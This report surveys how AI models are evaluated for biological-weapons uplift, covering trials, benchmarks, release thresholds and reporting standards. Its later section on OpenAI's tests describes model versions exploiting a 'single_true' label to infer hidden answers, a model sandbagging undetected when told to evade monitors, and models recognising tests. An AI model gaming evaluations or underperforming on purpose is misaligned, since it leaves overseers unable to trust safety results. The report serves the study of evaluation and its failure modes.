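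The Institute also found in internal studies that novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that heavier users were more likely to succeed. Among Active Site's participants, there was no clear link between model use and success in cell culture. Where there is a link, the model may have helped, or more determined people may have both worked harder and used the model more. Comparing them with similar people who had no model would separate these explanations.

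The earliest trials, now mainly of historical interest, tested planning. In 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest at RAND had people plan a hypothetical biological attack with or without language models, and experts judged how viable the plans were. Viability did not differ significantly between plans made with and without a model. One of the two models slightly lowered the scores and the other slightly raised them, and refusals hindered the participants. The exercise was good evidence that the chatbots of the time added little to a search engine, but it provides almost no evidence about the far more capable models of late 2026.

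### Trials with newer models

AI companies now run some trials of their own, mostly on planning. In Anthropic's virology trial of its models, specialists count the mistakes that would stop each participant's plan from working, called critical failures. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the company's evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, participants averaged 4.3 critical failures with that model and 6.6 with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, and nobody produced a complete protocol.

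The fall from 6.6 to 4.3 critical failures suggests real progress, but the measure is noisy. Participants with Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, fewer than those with the newer Opus 4.6. Either the newer model gave worse help or the gap was partly chance, so a difference of one failure between models is weak evidence by itself. A plan with four critical failures would not work, though an expert might be able to spot and repair some of them.

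By August 2026 Anthropic had concluded from its own assessments that another model, Fable 5, could give a malicious actor significant uplift, meaning abilities the person could not find anywhere else. This is a much more worrying judgement than Active Site's results would support for the models of a year earlier. The admission is more credible because it goes against Anthropic's commercial interest in selling access to the model it built. But it doesn't replace a published trial, because outsiders can't tell how large the effect was or for whom.

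Every trial faces this timing problem. Active Site's participants got access to GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so most of their work relied on older models. The results appeared about six months after the trial ended. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counts four leading models released during the trial. Companies usually release a model within days or weeks of finishing it, which is too soon to run an eight-week trial first.

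METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using benchmarks to check each model in between. This would work best for models that a company can still restrict after release, unlike downloadable ones.

The control group's results stay useful for longer. People with only a search engine will probably do about as well next year as in 2025, as long as researchers can keep AI out of their search results. Researchers can therefore compare control groups in future trials with Active Site's 6.6%. Before the trial, experts disagreed widely about what novices could do unaided, and many guessed too high.

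### Novices or experts

Nearly all the larger trials recruited novices, and critics say these trials tested the wrong people. A trained biologist can ask precise questions, recognise bad advice and do the practical work. If a model ever lets people do something very dangerous that they would otherwise fail to do, trained people will probably be the first to succeed. By the time a trial detects large uplift among novices, the more serious uplift among trained people may already have happened.

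Researchers who study novices reply that novices far outnumber people with biological training. Most trained people also have careers and colleagues, which may make them less likely to attempt harm and easier to notice if they do.

Which group matters more depends on numbers that nobody knows well. Suppose 100,000 beginners and 1,000 trained bakers each try to make an elaborate wedding cake, and 100 beginners (0.1%) and 200 bakers (20%) succeed. A chatbot that doubled both success rates would add 100 successful beginners and 200 successful bakers, so most of the increase would come from the bakers. If it raised the beginners' rate fivefold and still doubled the bakers', it would add 400 beginners, and most of the increase would come from them. A trial with novices provides only one of the figures needed for this calculation.

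There is little evidence on how much models help experts. In early 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4's effect on biological planning with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the biologists and by 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant, but the larger gain for biologists fits the idea that people who know more can get more from a model. Anthropic has also run planning trials with biologists. Laboratory trials with experts are harder to arrange. METR says that experts are difficult to recruit and that success is harder to define for new research than for an established procedure, and it recommends starting pilots now.

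The line between the two groups may also be less firm than the dispute suggests. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the term "tacit knowledge" covers skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose a failure that no manual covers. They note that about 7,500 students a year, including some still at school, compete in iGEM, an international contest in engineering biology.

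Active Site's results support part of this argument. Many experts expected cell culture to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet 55% of the novices with only the internet managed it. But fewer than one in five people in either group completed molecular cloning or virus production, even with eight weeks and a fully equipped laboratory. Beginners can learn some basic skills, but this does not show that they can combine them in a difficult project. Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a barrier.

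### How much weight a trial deserves

SecureBio compares benchmarks to test-tube studies, which implies that trials with people should count for more. The METR author agrees up to a point and calls such trials "first among equals". A trial is the most direct measure of the outcome that matters, but its result depends on both what the model can do and how well the participants use it. If people are still learning to use models, a disappointing result may partly reflect their inexperience, and the same model could provide more uplift a year later.

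Good benchmarks are not always cheaper than trials with people, which weakens the cost argument for relying on them. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million. METR estimates that the VCT cost about $0.4 million and LAB-Bench $2.9 million, and models overtook experts on both fairly quickly. Once a trial has participants and a laboratory, adding another model costs little. METR thinks the shortage of skilled staff is a larger obstacle than cost, since the trial took four people more than a year of full-time work. METR's analysis was written by someone who helped to run the trial and wants more of them, but the figures at least show that a good benchmark can be expensive.

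Low scores on a hard benchmark can help to rule out expert-level assistance, but now that models outscore the experts, a benchmark can't show how much they help a real person. A trial can estimate that, but only if enough participants succeed. Active Site's main result is too imprecise to show that the models were safe, just as a high VCT score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous.

Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest combining trials and benchmarks by running a large trial, finding the points where a model made a difference, and turning those points into a benchmark that researchers can repeat on every new model. Rodriguez and colleagues have already done something similar, comparing the advice that 2025 and 2026 models gave on the problems Active Site's participants faced. Unlike most benchmark questions, questions taken from a trial have the vague wording and missing details of real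 requests from beginners. Better answers to these questions can indicate when a new trial is most needed, but they don't prove that a novice would follow the advice successfully.

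## What a score can justify in a release decision

A company often has to decide what to do with a new model within days of finishing it, long before anyone could run a laboratory trial. It can release the model as it is, add safeguards, limit access to vetted users, or withhold the model. Some of these options are much more burdensome than others, so they require different amounts of evidence.

### Ruling out and ruling in

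Evaluators rule out a capability by showing that a model lacks it, usually through a low score on a test that a capable model would pass. To rule in a risk, they have to show that the model removes a real obstacle for someone trying to do harm. According to NTI, a low score helps rule out a capability only if the test was sensitive to that capability and the evaluator got the model's best performance. Otherwise, the score may reflect a poor test or poor prompting.

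Benchmarks are better at ruling out danger than at confirming it, because a model needs knowledge to help someone do harm, but knowledge alone may not be enough. Suppose 200 of 1,000 models could help a novice do harm. Of those 200, 98% pass a knowledge test, as do 60% of the 800 harmless models.

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 196 | 4 |
| Harmless models | 480 | 320 |

Before the test, each model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. If a model fails, that chance drops to about 1% (4 out of 324), which is very reassuring. If it passes, the chance rises only modestly, to 29% (196 out of 676).

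A failing score is less reassuring if testers elicit the model's abilities poorly. If clumsy prompting caused 30% of the models that should have passed to fail, a failing model would have a 12% chance of being dangerous.

A model can get full marks on a task without establishing that it poses a risk. When SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra on evading the screening of DNA orders, one response earned full credit on both marking criteria, which SecureBio had never seen before. But according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), SecureBio's experts had doubts about the response's efficiency and reliability, so it was unclear whether the approach would work in practice.

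Once leading models outscore the specialists on a test like the VCT, their scores can no longer rule out a risk. A further rise in the score doesn't show that the risk is real either, because the remaining obstacles may have nothing to do with knowledge. The developer then has to act without a clear answer or find a harder test.

### Precautionary decisions in 2025

Anthropic reached this point in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published plan for handling dangerous capabilities, includes protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These are for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

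Anthropic describes its decision to apply ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 as precautionary. The model's improved results meant that the company could no longer confidently rule out such help, but it did not conclude that the model could provide it. An earlier model, Claude 3 Opus, had not reached even the company's most cautious biological thresholds.

The protections included classifiers that block certain weapons-related output, and slower, more powerful classifiers that look for attempts to get around the blocks. Anthropic also offered rewards to people who reported general ways of defeating its defences, and paid outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for signs of such methods. It exempted some users from the output blocks after checking their organisations and security practices. Most people could still use the model for most purposes, so the precaution gave up much less of the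 model's benefit than withholding it would have.

OpenAI made a similar choice. Fortune (2025) reported in June that the company expected its upcoming models to reach the "High" biology level in its Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy. This level concerns help for people with little scientific training. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code, as High and activated the matching safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice.

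Acting on such incomplete evidence can be reasonable if the precaution is cheap compared with the possible harm. A safeguard is worth having when

(reduction in the probability of a disaster) × (cost of the disaster) > cost of the safeguard

Suppose a disaster would cost $100 billion, and a set of filters would cost $50 million, including the value of the legitimate work they block. The filters are worthwhile if they lower the probability of the disaster by more than 1 in 2,000. A one-year delay costing $5 billion would have to lower it by more than 1 in 20. A high VCT score might therefore justify filters but not a long delay.

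This reasoning depends on a probability that nobody can measure, so anyone who imagines a large enough disaster can use the formula to justify almost any restriction. Restrictions also burden people outside the company, such as the biologists who got a weaker model when Anthropic first blocked almost all biology queries to Fable 5.

### Epoch AI's review of eight companies

In a June 2025 analysis for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg examined whether the published tests supported Anthropic's decision. They reviewed the latest public reports from eight companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The three most common benchmarks were the VCT, parts of LAB-Bench, and the biology and chemistry parts of WMDP.

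Ho and Berg consider the VCT much more informative about real risk than LAB-Bench or WMDP, partly because its questions target practical knowledge relevant to making animal viruses. LAB-Bench covers general biology, and its ProtocolQA questions use published protocols with errors inserted. Those errors may not resemble the ones people make in the lab, and someone planning harm could look up the correct protocol. Ho and Berg found many WMDP questions closer to a science quiz, perhaps because Li and colleagues designed the test to support unlearning.

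This ranking concerns what the tests measure, so it still holds now that models outscore the experts on the VCT. Ho and Berg thought that beating specialists on such a difficult practical test made it more credible that models could help amateurs, but they remained sceptical of inferring uplift from any multiple-choice score.

They could say much less about the companies' private tests. Besides the missing scoring range for Anthropic's trial, companies often didn't say how they had elicited the model's abilities, whether that effort was sufficient, or who had done the red-teaming. None of these details seems likely to help an attacker. Ho and Berg suggest that how much a company should disclose depends partly on whether its results are meant to inform scientists, policymakers or its own decisions, since each use requires different details.

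The amount of testing also varied. Anthropic reported ten biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4, while OpenAI reported four for o3 and o4-mini, in a shorter biology section than it had published for some earlier models. Companies rarely ran each other's private tests, so outsiders could not tell, for example, how o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's trial, even though it and Claude Opus 4 had broadly similar general abilities. Outside evaluators covered more models but tested less often, and some of their reports did not name the models.

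Ho and Berg concluded that the evaluations did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. They still found Anthropic's caution largely justified, because the evidence made the risk plausible and could not rule it out. These conclusions are compatible because Anthropic only had to show that the risk remained possible. But the same argument would support keeping the safeguards indefinitely if nobody developed tests that could rule out the risk, so it works best as a reason to act while better evidence is being gathered.

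### The sceptical case

A few months before Anthropic's decision, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) published a more critical review, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They argue that a claim of added risk needs both a sound threat model and a reliable way to test it, and that research at the time had neither. They examined two proposed dangers: language models that help people find information and make plans, and specialised biological AI tools that help people design harmful agents.

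They found four studies of language models. In the earliest, small groups of students used chatbots to explore how someone might cause a pandemic, and the researchers concluded that the technology would make dangerous agents widely accessible. But the study had no comparison group with only the internet, so it could not show that the chatbots added anything. RAND and OpenAI included this comparison, and neither found a statistically significant effect. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 without giving full details of its method or the statistical significance. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific took part in all the studies except the one with students, which makes those three less independent of each other.

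Peppin and colleagues also object that these studies covered only the first steps toward an attack. Someone with harmful intentions needs an idea, then biological data, then a living agent, and finally a way to test and release it. No study had linked better access to information with success at the later steps. The researchers recommend studying the whole process and paying more attention to AI built for biology than to general-purpose models. They also advise governments against requiring tests that lack a sound scientific basis.

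The criticism of the early studies is convincing, and the students' study supports almost no conclusion about uplift. But a small study that finds no significant effect is weak evidence that there is none, since even Active Site's much larger trial had a wide margin of error. The reviewers also based their conclusion that language models posed no immediate risk on the models of 2024. Leading models have since outscored the specialists on the VCT, and the later computer-based study found large gains for novices on written tasks.

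The argument about the chain needs more care. If an attempt has to succeed at every stage, then

chance of success = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₖ*

where each *p* is the chance of getting through a stage, given success at the earlier ones. Suppose there are three stages with chances of 50%, 10% and 5%. The overall chance is 0.25%. A model that raises the second chance from 10% to 20% doubles the total to 0.5%, even though the last stage is as hard as before. Difficult later stages therefore keep the total low, but they do not stop help at an earlier stage from increasing it in proportion. A model that improves only the first stage, from 50% to 60%, raises the total to just 0.3%.

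A developer therefore needs to know which stage a benchmark represents and how hard that stage already was. Peppin and colleagues are right that a score provides neither piece of information.

The advice to concentrate on specialised tools has become harder to follow. Using those tools used to require a trained person in most cases, but general-purpose models can now operate them. SecureBio found that two versions of GPT-6 Astra were the first models it had tested to complete a protein design task within the limits on time and computing.

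### Hands and equipment

Question tests miss physical skill almost entirely. Sceptics often point to somatic tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn with their hands, such as a potter's sense of how hard to press the clay. A model can explain such a skill, but a written test cannot show whether someone who reads the explanation could perform it. Planning trials on a computer have the same limitation.

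Ho and Berg think this objection has some force but may be overstated. In the expert discussions of synthetic virology they reviewed, manual skill was one obstacle among several rather than the central one. Much tacit knowledge is also mental, such as recognising what a strange result means, and the VCT tests some of it. Anyone who regards tacit knowledge in general as the main barrier should therefore worry more when models do well on the VCT. High scores give less reason for worry to someone concerned only with manual skill, who would learn more from a laboratory trial.

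Equipment is a separate obstacle, since virologists note that making synthetic viruses takes a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive to set up and run and hard to acquire unnoticed. Existing tests barely cover this. A planning trial might include a question about getting laboratory access, but writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out.

Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and materials, and treat this as a sign of how high the barrier is. The same figure can also be a reason for concern, because equipment is no obstacle for these people and a model might supply whatever else they lack. Help with an unfamiliar design problem may matter more to them than beginner-level troubleshooting.

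Laboratory trials would not completely settle the matter either. Ho and Berg warn that trial conditions can make uplift look larger or smaller than it would be for a real attacker. A company that waited for an unambiguous trial might therefore never act.

### Thresholds in 2026

By 2026 both companies had largely stopped asking whether their best models might help a novice with a known threat, and they apply safeguards as if the models could. The harder decisions now concern new threats, where the companies are again trying to rule out that their models could help.

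Anthropic calls the two levels CB-1 and CB-2, for chemical and biological. It says a model reaches CB-1 if it can meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it can in effect replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In September 2026 the company judged, "with some uncertainty", that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It kept the same biology safeguards on Fable, the version for general use.

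In June, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, the company's highest threshold, but called the decision much less clear than for previous models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A model below CB-2 is therefore not necessarily safe, because it can still be dangerous in expert hands.

According to the online summary *Section 2*, the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on strict thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic now publishes regular reports on the risks of all its models together. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, records a change to the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. An overall assessment can take account of evidence that a score leaves out, but it gives outsiders less to check. A company that can revise its own threshold can also more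 easily reach the conclusion that suits it.

A company can save time by comparing a new model with one it has already assessed. In July, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5, and gave it the same ASL-3 protections as Claude Opus 4.8. Benchmarks suit such comparisons well because the tester can run both models under the same conditions. But if the company misjudged the earlier model, it will probably misjudge the new one too.

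OpenAI's equivalent of CB-2 is "Critical", the level above High. Its tests for this level mostly involve predicting or designing biology, and the answers come from experiments or computer models. The table shows results from the GPT-6 Astra system card, a public report on the model's abilities and safeguards. "Helpful-only" means a version trained not to refuse.

| Test | Threshold for concern | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra, helpful-only | Status |
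|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronavirus entry into cells | 0.75 or higher | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.45 | In use |
| Evolution of viruses that infect bacteria | 9.40 or lower | – | 13.13 | 12.58 | In use |
| Protein binding | 30% or higher | 7.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | Retired |
| DNA design | 90% or higher | 13.7% | 11.27% | – | Retired |

In the evolution test, the model receives genetic data from a 30-day experiment and predicts which mutations will appear next. The score is a negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the model assigned a higher probability to the mutations that appeared. If the scores are averages per mutation in natural logarithms, a model at the threshold would assign those mutations about *e*^(13.13 − 9.40) ≈ 42 times the probability that GPT-6 Astra did.

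OpenAI calls the thresholds for the two current tests preliminary. It set them after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it also used a simple statistical prediction for the evolution threshold. In the coronavirus test, the exact threshold matters less because GPT-6 Astra scored so far below it that it would also have missed a threshold of 0.5. A score of 0.7 would have been much harder to interpret. The helpful-only version did only slightly better, so refusals do not explain the low score.

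The retired tests show why a low score needs checking. Each question in the protein test offered five candidates, exactly one of which worked, but the test was meant to hide that number from the model. While reading transcripts, OpenAI found that some unfinished versions of the model had inferred it from a label in the testing software containing the phrase "single_true". With that information, a model could score about 20% by picking one candidate at random, against a threshold of 30%. GPT-6 Astra's 0% is also hard to interpret, because a model that chose several candidates each time might fail every question even if it had some knowledge of proteins.

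OpenAI dropped the DNA test because its answer key consisted of another AI system's predictions. A high score might have meant only that the model had learned to copy that system's mistakes.

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform in tests without being detected. This showed that it can sandbag when told to, but not that it tends to do so on its own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the next system card, worries about sandbagging in the biology results because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for biology. Mowshowitz doubts that it deserves the higher rating of Critical but is not confident.

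OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests it uses to assess High and Critical from "additional informational assessments". This helps readers because an exploratory test can reveal something new before anyone knows what score should cause concern. In the simulated laboratory task with harmless organisms, GPT-6.2 Astra had to plan and carry out what would have been weeks of work in an advanced, well-equipped facility. Turner reports that OpenAI has no threshold for this task yet, so the result cannot decide a release by itself. It can serve as a baseline for later models, provided OpenAI doesn't set the threshold just above whatever its next model scores.

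The red-teaming of GPT-6.2 Astra by two experts in pandemic science was also a pilot. They used a version without safeguards, in a secure setting, and kept their prompts short and open-ended to imitate an attacker without specialist knowledge who was looking for ideas. They found that the model struggled to come up with novel threats, which is reassuring about that kind of attacker but weaker evidence about a specialist who could guide the model, correct it and persist. OpenAI published the finding but not the details, which could be hazardous.

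These tests did not stop GPT-6.2 Astra's release, but a safeguard test by SecureBio led OpenAI to strengthen the model's own refusals before launch. When a developer can no longer rule out a capability, testing the safeguards becomes more useful than testing the capability, because the developer can still improve them.

### What laws and commitments require

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including by testing them as an attacker would, and to reduce the risks they find. The Act mentions biological threats among these risks. In the United States, California's SB 53, as signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with biological weapons. Neither law specifies a benchmark or a passing score, so developers still largely choose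 how to test their models.

US federal policy has relied more on voluntary promises. An October 2023 executive order made biological threats a focus of AI testing and set a lower computing threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In September 2026, Trump signed an accord on AI safety with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord had no deadlines until the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on them on 3 December.

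*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company is to set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. The companies are also to publish a plan for technical safety controls by that date. *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (CFi.CN, 2026), a Chinese financial news brief, lists biosecurity among the subjects of that plan. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January, and reviews by company boards are also due in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

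The accord is nonbinding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes, and Faisal adds that it has no penalties for missing a date. A company can meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor, even if the auditor hasn't tested anything yet. Whether the commitment improves biological testing will depend on how much access auditors have to models without safeguards, how much time they get before release, and how free they are to publish what they find.

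Even good auditors might disagree about what a result justifies. NTI's working group plans an exercise in which evaluators apply the same finding to decisions about safeguards and release. The group wants to learn whether they disagree about the evidence, about who might attack and how, or about how much risk to accept. An auditor can help with the evidence, but under the accord it is still largely up to the companies to decide how much risk is acceptable.

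## Reporting results without spreading hazardous detail

People who rely on someone else's test result have to judge it from the written report, so the report needs enough detail to show whether the test was sound. But some details could help a wrongdoer. A laboratory that tests safes has a similar problem. It can tell buyers a lot by publishing how long each safe resisted and what class of tools the testers used, but publishing where to drill would help burglars more than buyers.

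A report on a biology test can give away hazardous information, such as a prompt that got past a model's safeguards. It can also create what the Frontier Model Forum calls an attention hazard, by showing wrongdoers which public facts or which model to look at. But McCaslin and colleagues argue that governments and other outsiders need thorough reports to avoid being too cautious or not cautious enough.

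### What STREAM asks for

McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM in 2025 as a standard for reporting results from benchmarks of chemical and biological ability. They consulted 23 experts from government, AI companies, universities and civil society. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups, but no single test has to meet them all. Twenty apply to a VCT score with an expert baseline, because the other eight concern written answers or tests without a human baseline.

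To meet the threat relevance criteria, the report should describe who might misuse the model, what they might do, and which of the model's abilities would help them. It should state which scores would be strong evidence that the model has or lacks those abilities, and whether the company chose those scores before running the test. It should also include a typical question with an answer. A company can black out the name of a pathogen and still show readers whether the expected answer is a fact or a plan.

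To describe how a test was built and scored, a report should give the number of questions, the answer format, and who wrote and checked the answer key. A company that used only some of the questions should explain how it chose them, since picking the hardest ones would lower the score. If people marked written answers, the report should give their qualifications and how often they agreed. If an AI model marked them, the report should name the model and state whether anyone compared its marks with an expert's.

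When describing elicitation, the report should identify the model version, the active safeguards, any attempts to get past them, and the prompts, tools and limits the testers used. A company that tested only an early version should estimate how that version's abilities differed from those of the released model.

Under model performance, McCaslin and colleagues ask for summary scores, the number of runs, a margin of error, and any results under other conditions, such as with different safeguards. They expect that the highest score will usually be worth reporting alongside the average, because one dangerous answer could matter even if the rest are harmless. Reporting both matters more for written tasks than for the VCT, where the best of ten runs will usually be only two or three points above the average.

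A human baseline needs almost as much description as the model's score. The report should say how many people took the test, how the company found them, what qualifications, time and resources they had, and how their test differed from the model's. A company without a baseline should explain why and offer another comparison. Earlier models are convenient for this, but McCaslin and colleagues warn that comparing each model with the last can hide a gradual rise. If each model scores three points more than the one before, no single release looks alarming, but the scores rise 30 points over ten releases.

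A company can address the interpretation criteria once for the whole report. It should state its conclusion about risk, the evidence that mattered most, and the results that would have changed its mind. It should predict how much better users might get the model to perform over the next three to six months, or over one to two years if the model is downloadable. It should also say how long its safety team had to consider the results before release, and whether anyone seriously disagreed. Outsiders would struggle to learn these last two facts otherwise. If the team had two days and three of its eight members objected, for example, readers would have good reason to trust the conclusion less.

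Graders give one point for fully meeting a criterion, half a point for meeting its minimum, and nothing otherwise. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully meets every applicable criterion. The information must be in the report itself. A company that gives a VCT score without the experts' average loses points, even though SecureBio has published that average.

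STREAM grades only the reporting of a test. A company could fully describe a badly designed test and get a perfect mark, so nobody should use the mark to judge whether a model is safe. NTI gives a similar caution about the shared reporting template its working group plans. Good reporting can show that two evaluators used different settings, but it can't show that their tests measure the same thing.

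### Showing sensitive details to a third party

Some of the information companies are asked to report under STREAM would be dangerous to publish. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the company show it to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and include that party's statement in the report. A company that does this loses no marks for the omission. For example, if testers spent six weeks looking for ways past a model's refusals, the public report can give the number of methods and the hours of work, while the institute reads the methods and states whether the search was thorough.

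Company accounts work in much the same way, since shareholders read the auditor's opinion and never see the invoices. The arrangement's value depends on what the third party did. Readers learn almost nothing from a statement that an institute received the prompts. If the institute spent a week trying to improve the prompts and raised the score by only one point, that is evidence that the company got close to the model's best performance. Readers also need to know who chose the third party, because a company that can replace a critical reviewer has some influence over the next statement.

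### Three companies' reports compared with STREAM

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (October 2025), three of STREAM's developers graded three of the most detailed model reports of spring 2025, those on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the companies could not have followed it.

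Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were at best partly met, and seven were not met by any. Individual tests met fewer criteria than the reports did together. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to a test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions. No test in the Claude report met more than 11 of 23, and none in the Gemini report met more than 5 of 19.

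Companies often left out information that others included. For the VCT, Google DeepMind gave margins of error but not the experts' score, while Anthropic and OpenAI gave the experts' score but no margins of error. Each company could easily add the missing figures. All three reports lacked sample questions, full details of elicitation, and the specific results that would have changed the company's conclusion. For example, readers could not tell from Anthropic's description whether its private set of 33 questions about biological weapons tested recall or planning, and one redacted question would have helped.

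The reports on the VCT also show how much the answer format matters. OpenAI used an early version in which each question had a single right answer, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. When SecureBio later tested the two models in the harder select-all format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format may have hidden a clear improvement in troubleshooting, and a reader of OpenAI's report would have thought that o3 was no better than o1. OpenAI stated the format, but it could hardly have warned readers about the difference because SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method.

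The researchers' own example of a good baseline has the same problem. They added experts' scores to Google DeepMind's results and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and may have matched them on the other three. But the experts took the VCT in a harder format than Gemini did, as the researchers acknowledge in a caption.

Grading also takes judgement. Two of the three researchers graded most of the tests separately, then all three settled the differences and invited the companies to object. The researchers had also written the standard they were grading against, and they covered only three reports from a few months. They recommended repeating the exercise on newer models, and had the impression that reports had become more detailed over time. The thresholds in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card are a step towards specifying what would change the company's conclusion.

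### Who should receive which details

STREAM mainly lists what to report, while the Frontier Model Forum's March 2025 guidance covers who should receive the information. The Forum sorts information into three tiers, based on discussions among its member companies and other experts. An asterisk marks items that may move to a more restricted tier if the results are worrying.

| Tier | Who receives it | What it includes |
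|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Research question, branch of biology, general method, participants' backgrounds, models*, sample tasks*, method of analysis*, main findings*, limitations |
| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers, key suppliers | Full threat models*, detailed methods, detailed interpretation*, ways of enhancing the model for the test* |
| Private | The developer, the evaluator and relevant government agencies | Specific weaknesses of a model*, training data, private datasets |

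The Forum and STREAM disagree most about elicitation. STREAM asks companies to publish detailed methods, while the Forum would keep most of them within trusted networks and suggests publishing the hours of work or the general approach instead. The Forum acknowledges that many experts wanted the methods made public. Its caution is sensible for methods that defeat safeguards, but harder to justify for ordinary settings such as reasoning effort or the number of runs, which can change a score or its reliability and would barely help an attacker.

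Some experts told the Forum that companies should disclose more when they claim that a model lacks an ability. If a model has crossed a threshold, the Forum accepts that researchers may publish little beyond the overall level of risk. Varying disclosure with the result makes sense as a precaution, because a report on what a model can't do is of little use to an attacker. But it also means that the most worrying results get the least public checking, and that readers may take a thin report as a sign of bad news. A company could reduce both problems by deciding before the test which details it will publish whatever the result, and by having a third party review the rest.

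The Forum advises evaluators to keep a model's specific weaknesses private until the developer has fixed them or a set period, such as 12 months, has passed. It also warns against drawing undue attention to models that give harmful answers and have poor safeguards. But it allows evaluators to name a model that is already public, because outside security experts can then help fix the problem. That argument works for a model on a company's own servers, but nobody can repair every copy of a downloadable model, so naming one has less benefit. People deciding whether to release the next such model still need the result.

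*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), also distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies and developers as audiences. By default, ISED would publish as much as possible, whereas the Forum would share information more widely only when evaluators are highly confident that doing so is safe. ISED's exceptions are hazardous datasets, methods of attacking a model, and questions that could end up in training data. Instead of releasing a hazardous dataset, evaluators can publish how they built and checked it, perhaps with made-up sample questions.

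The two approaches would treat a dangerous prompt the same way but would differ on borderline details, such as a general description of the tools a model used. An evaluator needs a reason to publish the description under the Forum's approach and a reason to withhold it under ISED's. ISED's default seems better for these details because companies already have commercial reasons to say little.

### Rules for outside evaluators

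An outside evaluator also has to decide how much control to give the developer over the report. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of testing organisations separate from the Frontier Model Forum, addressed this in AEF-1, a standard and checklist. It came out on 4 December 2025, according to the *Governance* page of Transluce, the nonprofit that founded and chairs the network.

SecureBio helped write AEF-1 and groups its requirements under five aims: enough access and resources, few conflicts of interest, independent analysis, transparent methods and results, and protection of sensitive information. To meet the second aim, SecureBio accepts funding to cover the cost of some assessments, but payment never depends on the findings. It discloses in each public report whether it received funding.

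Developers can read SecureBio's reports before publication and ask it to remove confidential business information, but they can't remove results to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. SecureBio also withholds hazardous information, which it identifies using the list of topics that models should refuse in its BioTIER test, advice from academics, civil society and governments, or both. Using BioTIER makes sense because a public report shouldn't contain anything that a chatbot should refuse to say. When SecureBio removes something, it states whether the removal materially affects its conclusions.

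Business secrets can be hard to distinguish from unfavourable findings. The design of a filter may be a secret, while the share of harmful requests it misses is a finding. But if a developer insisted that the amount of reasoning its model used was confidential, the score would stay in the report and readers could no longer compare it with other scores. In such cases the statement about whether a removal matters is essential. When SecureBio considers results appropriate to disclose, it also publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's, so that the company can't present the findings out of context.

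Bak-Coleman (2026), a critic of the network, argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1's conflict-of-interest rules have large gaps. The rules don't cover recent employment, past consulting or pending job offers, and don't expressly prevent a competitor of the tested company from controlling the evaluator. An earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), describes the network's twelve members as closely tied to the AI industry through their funding and staff.

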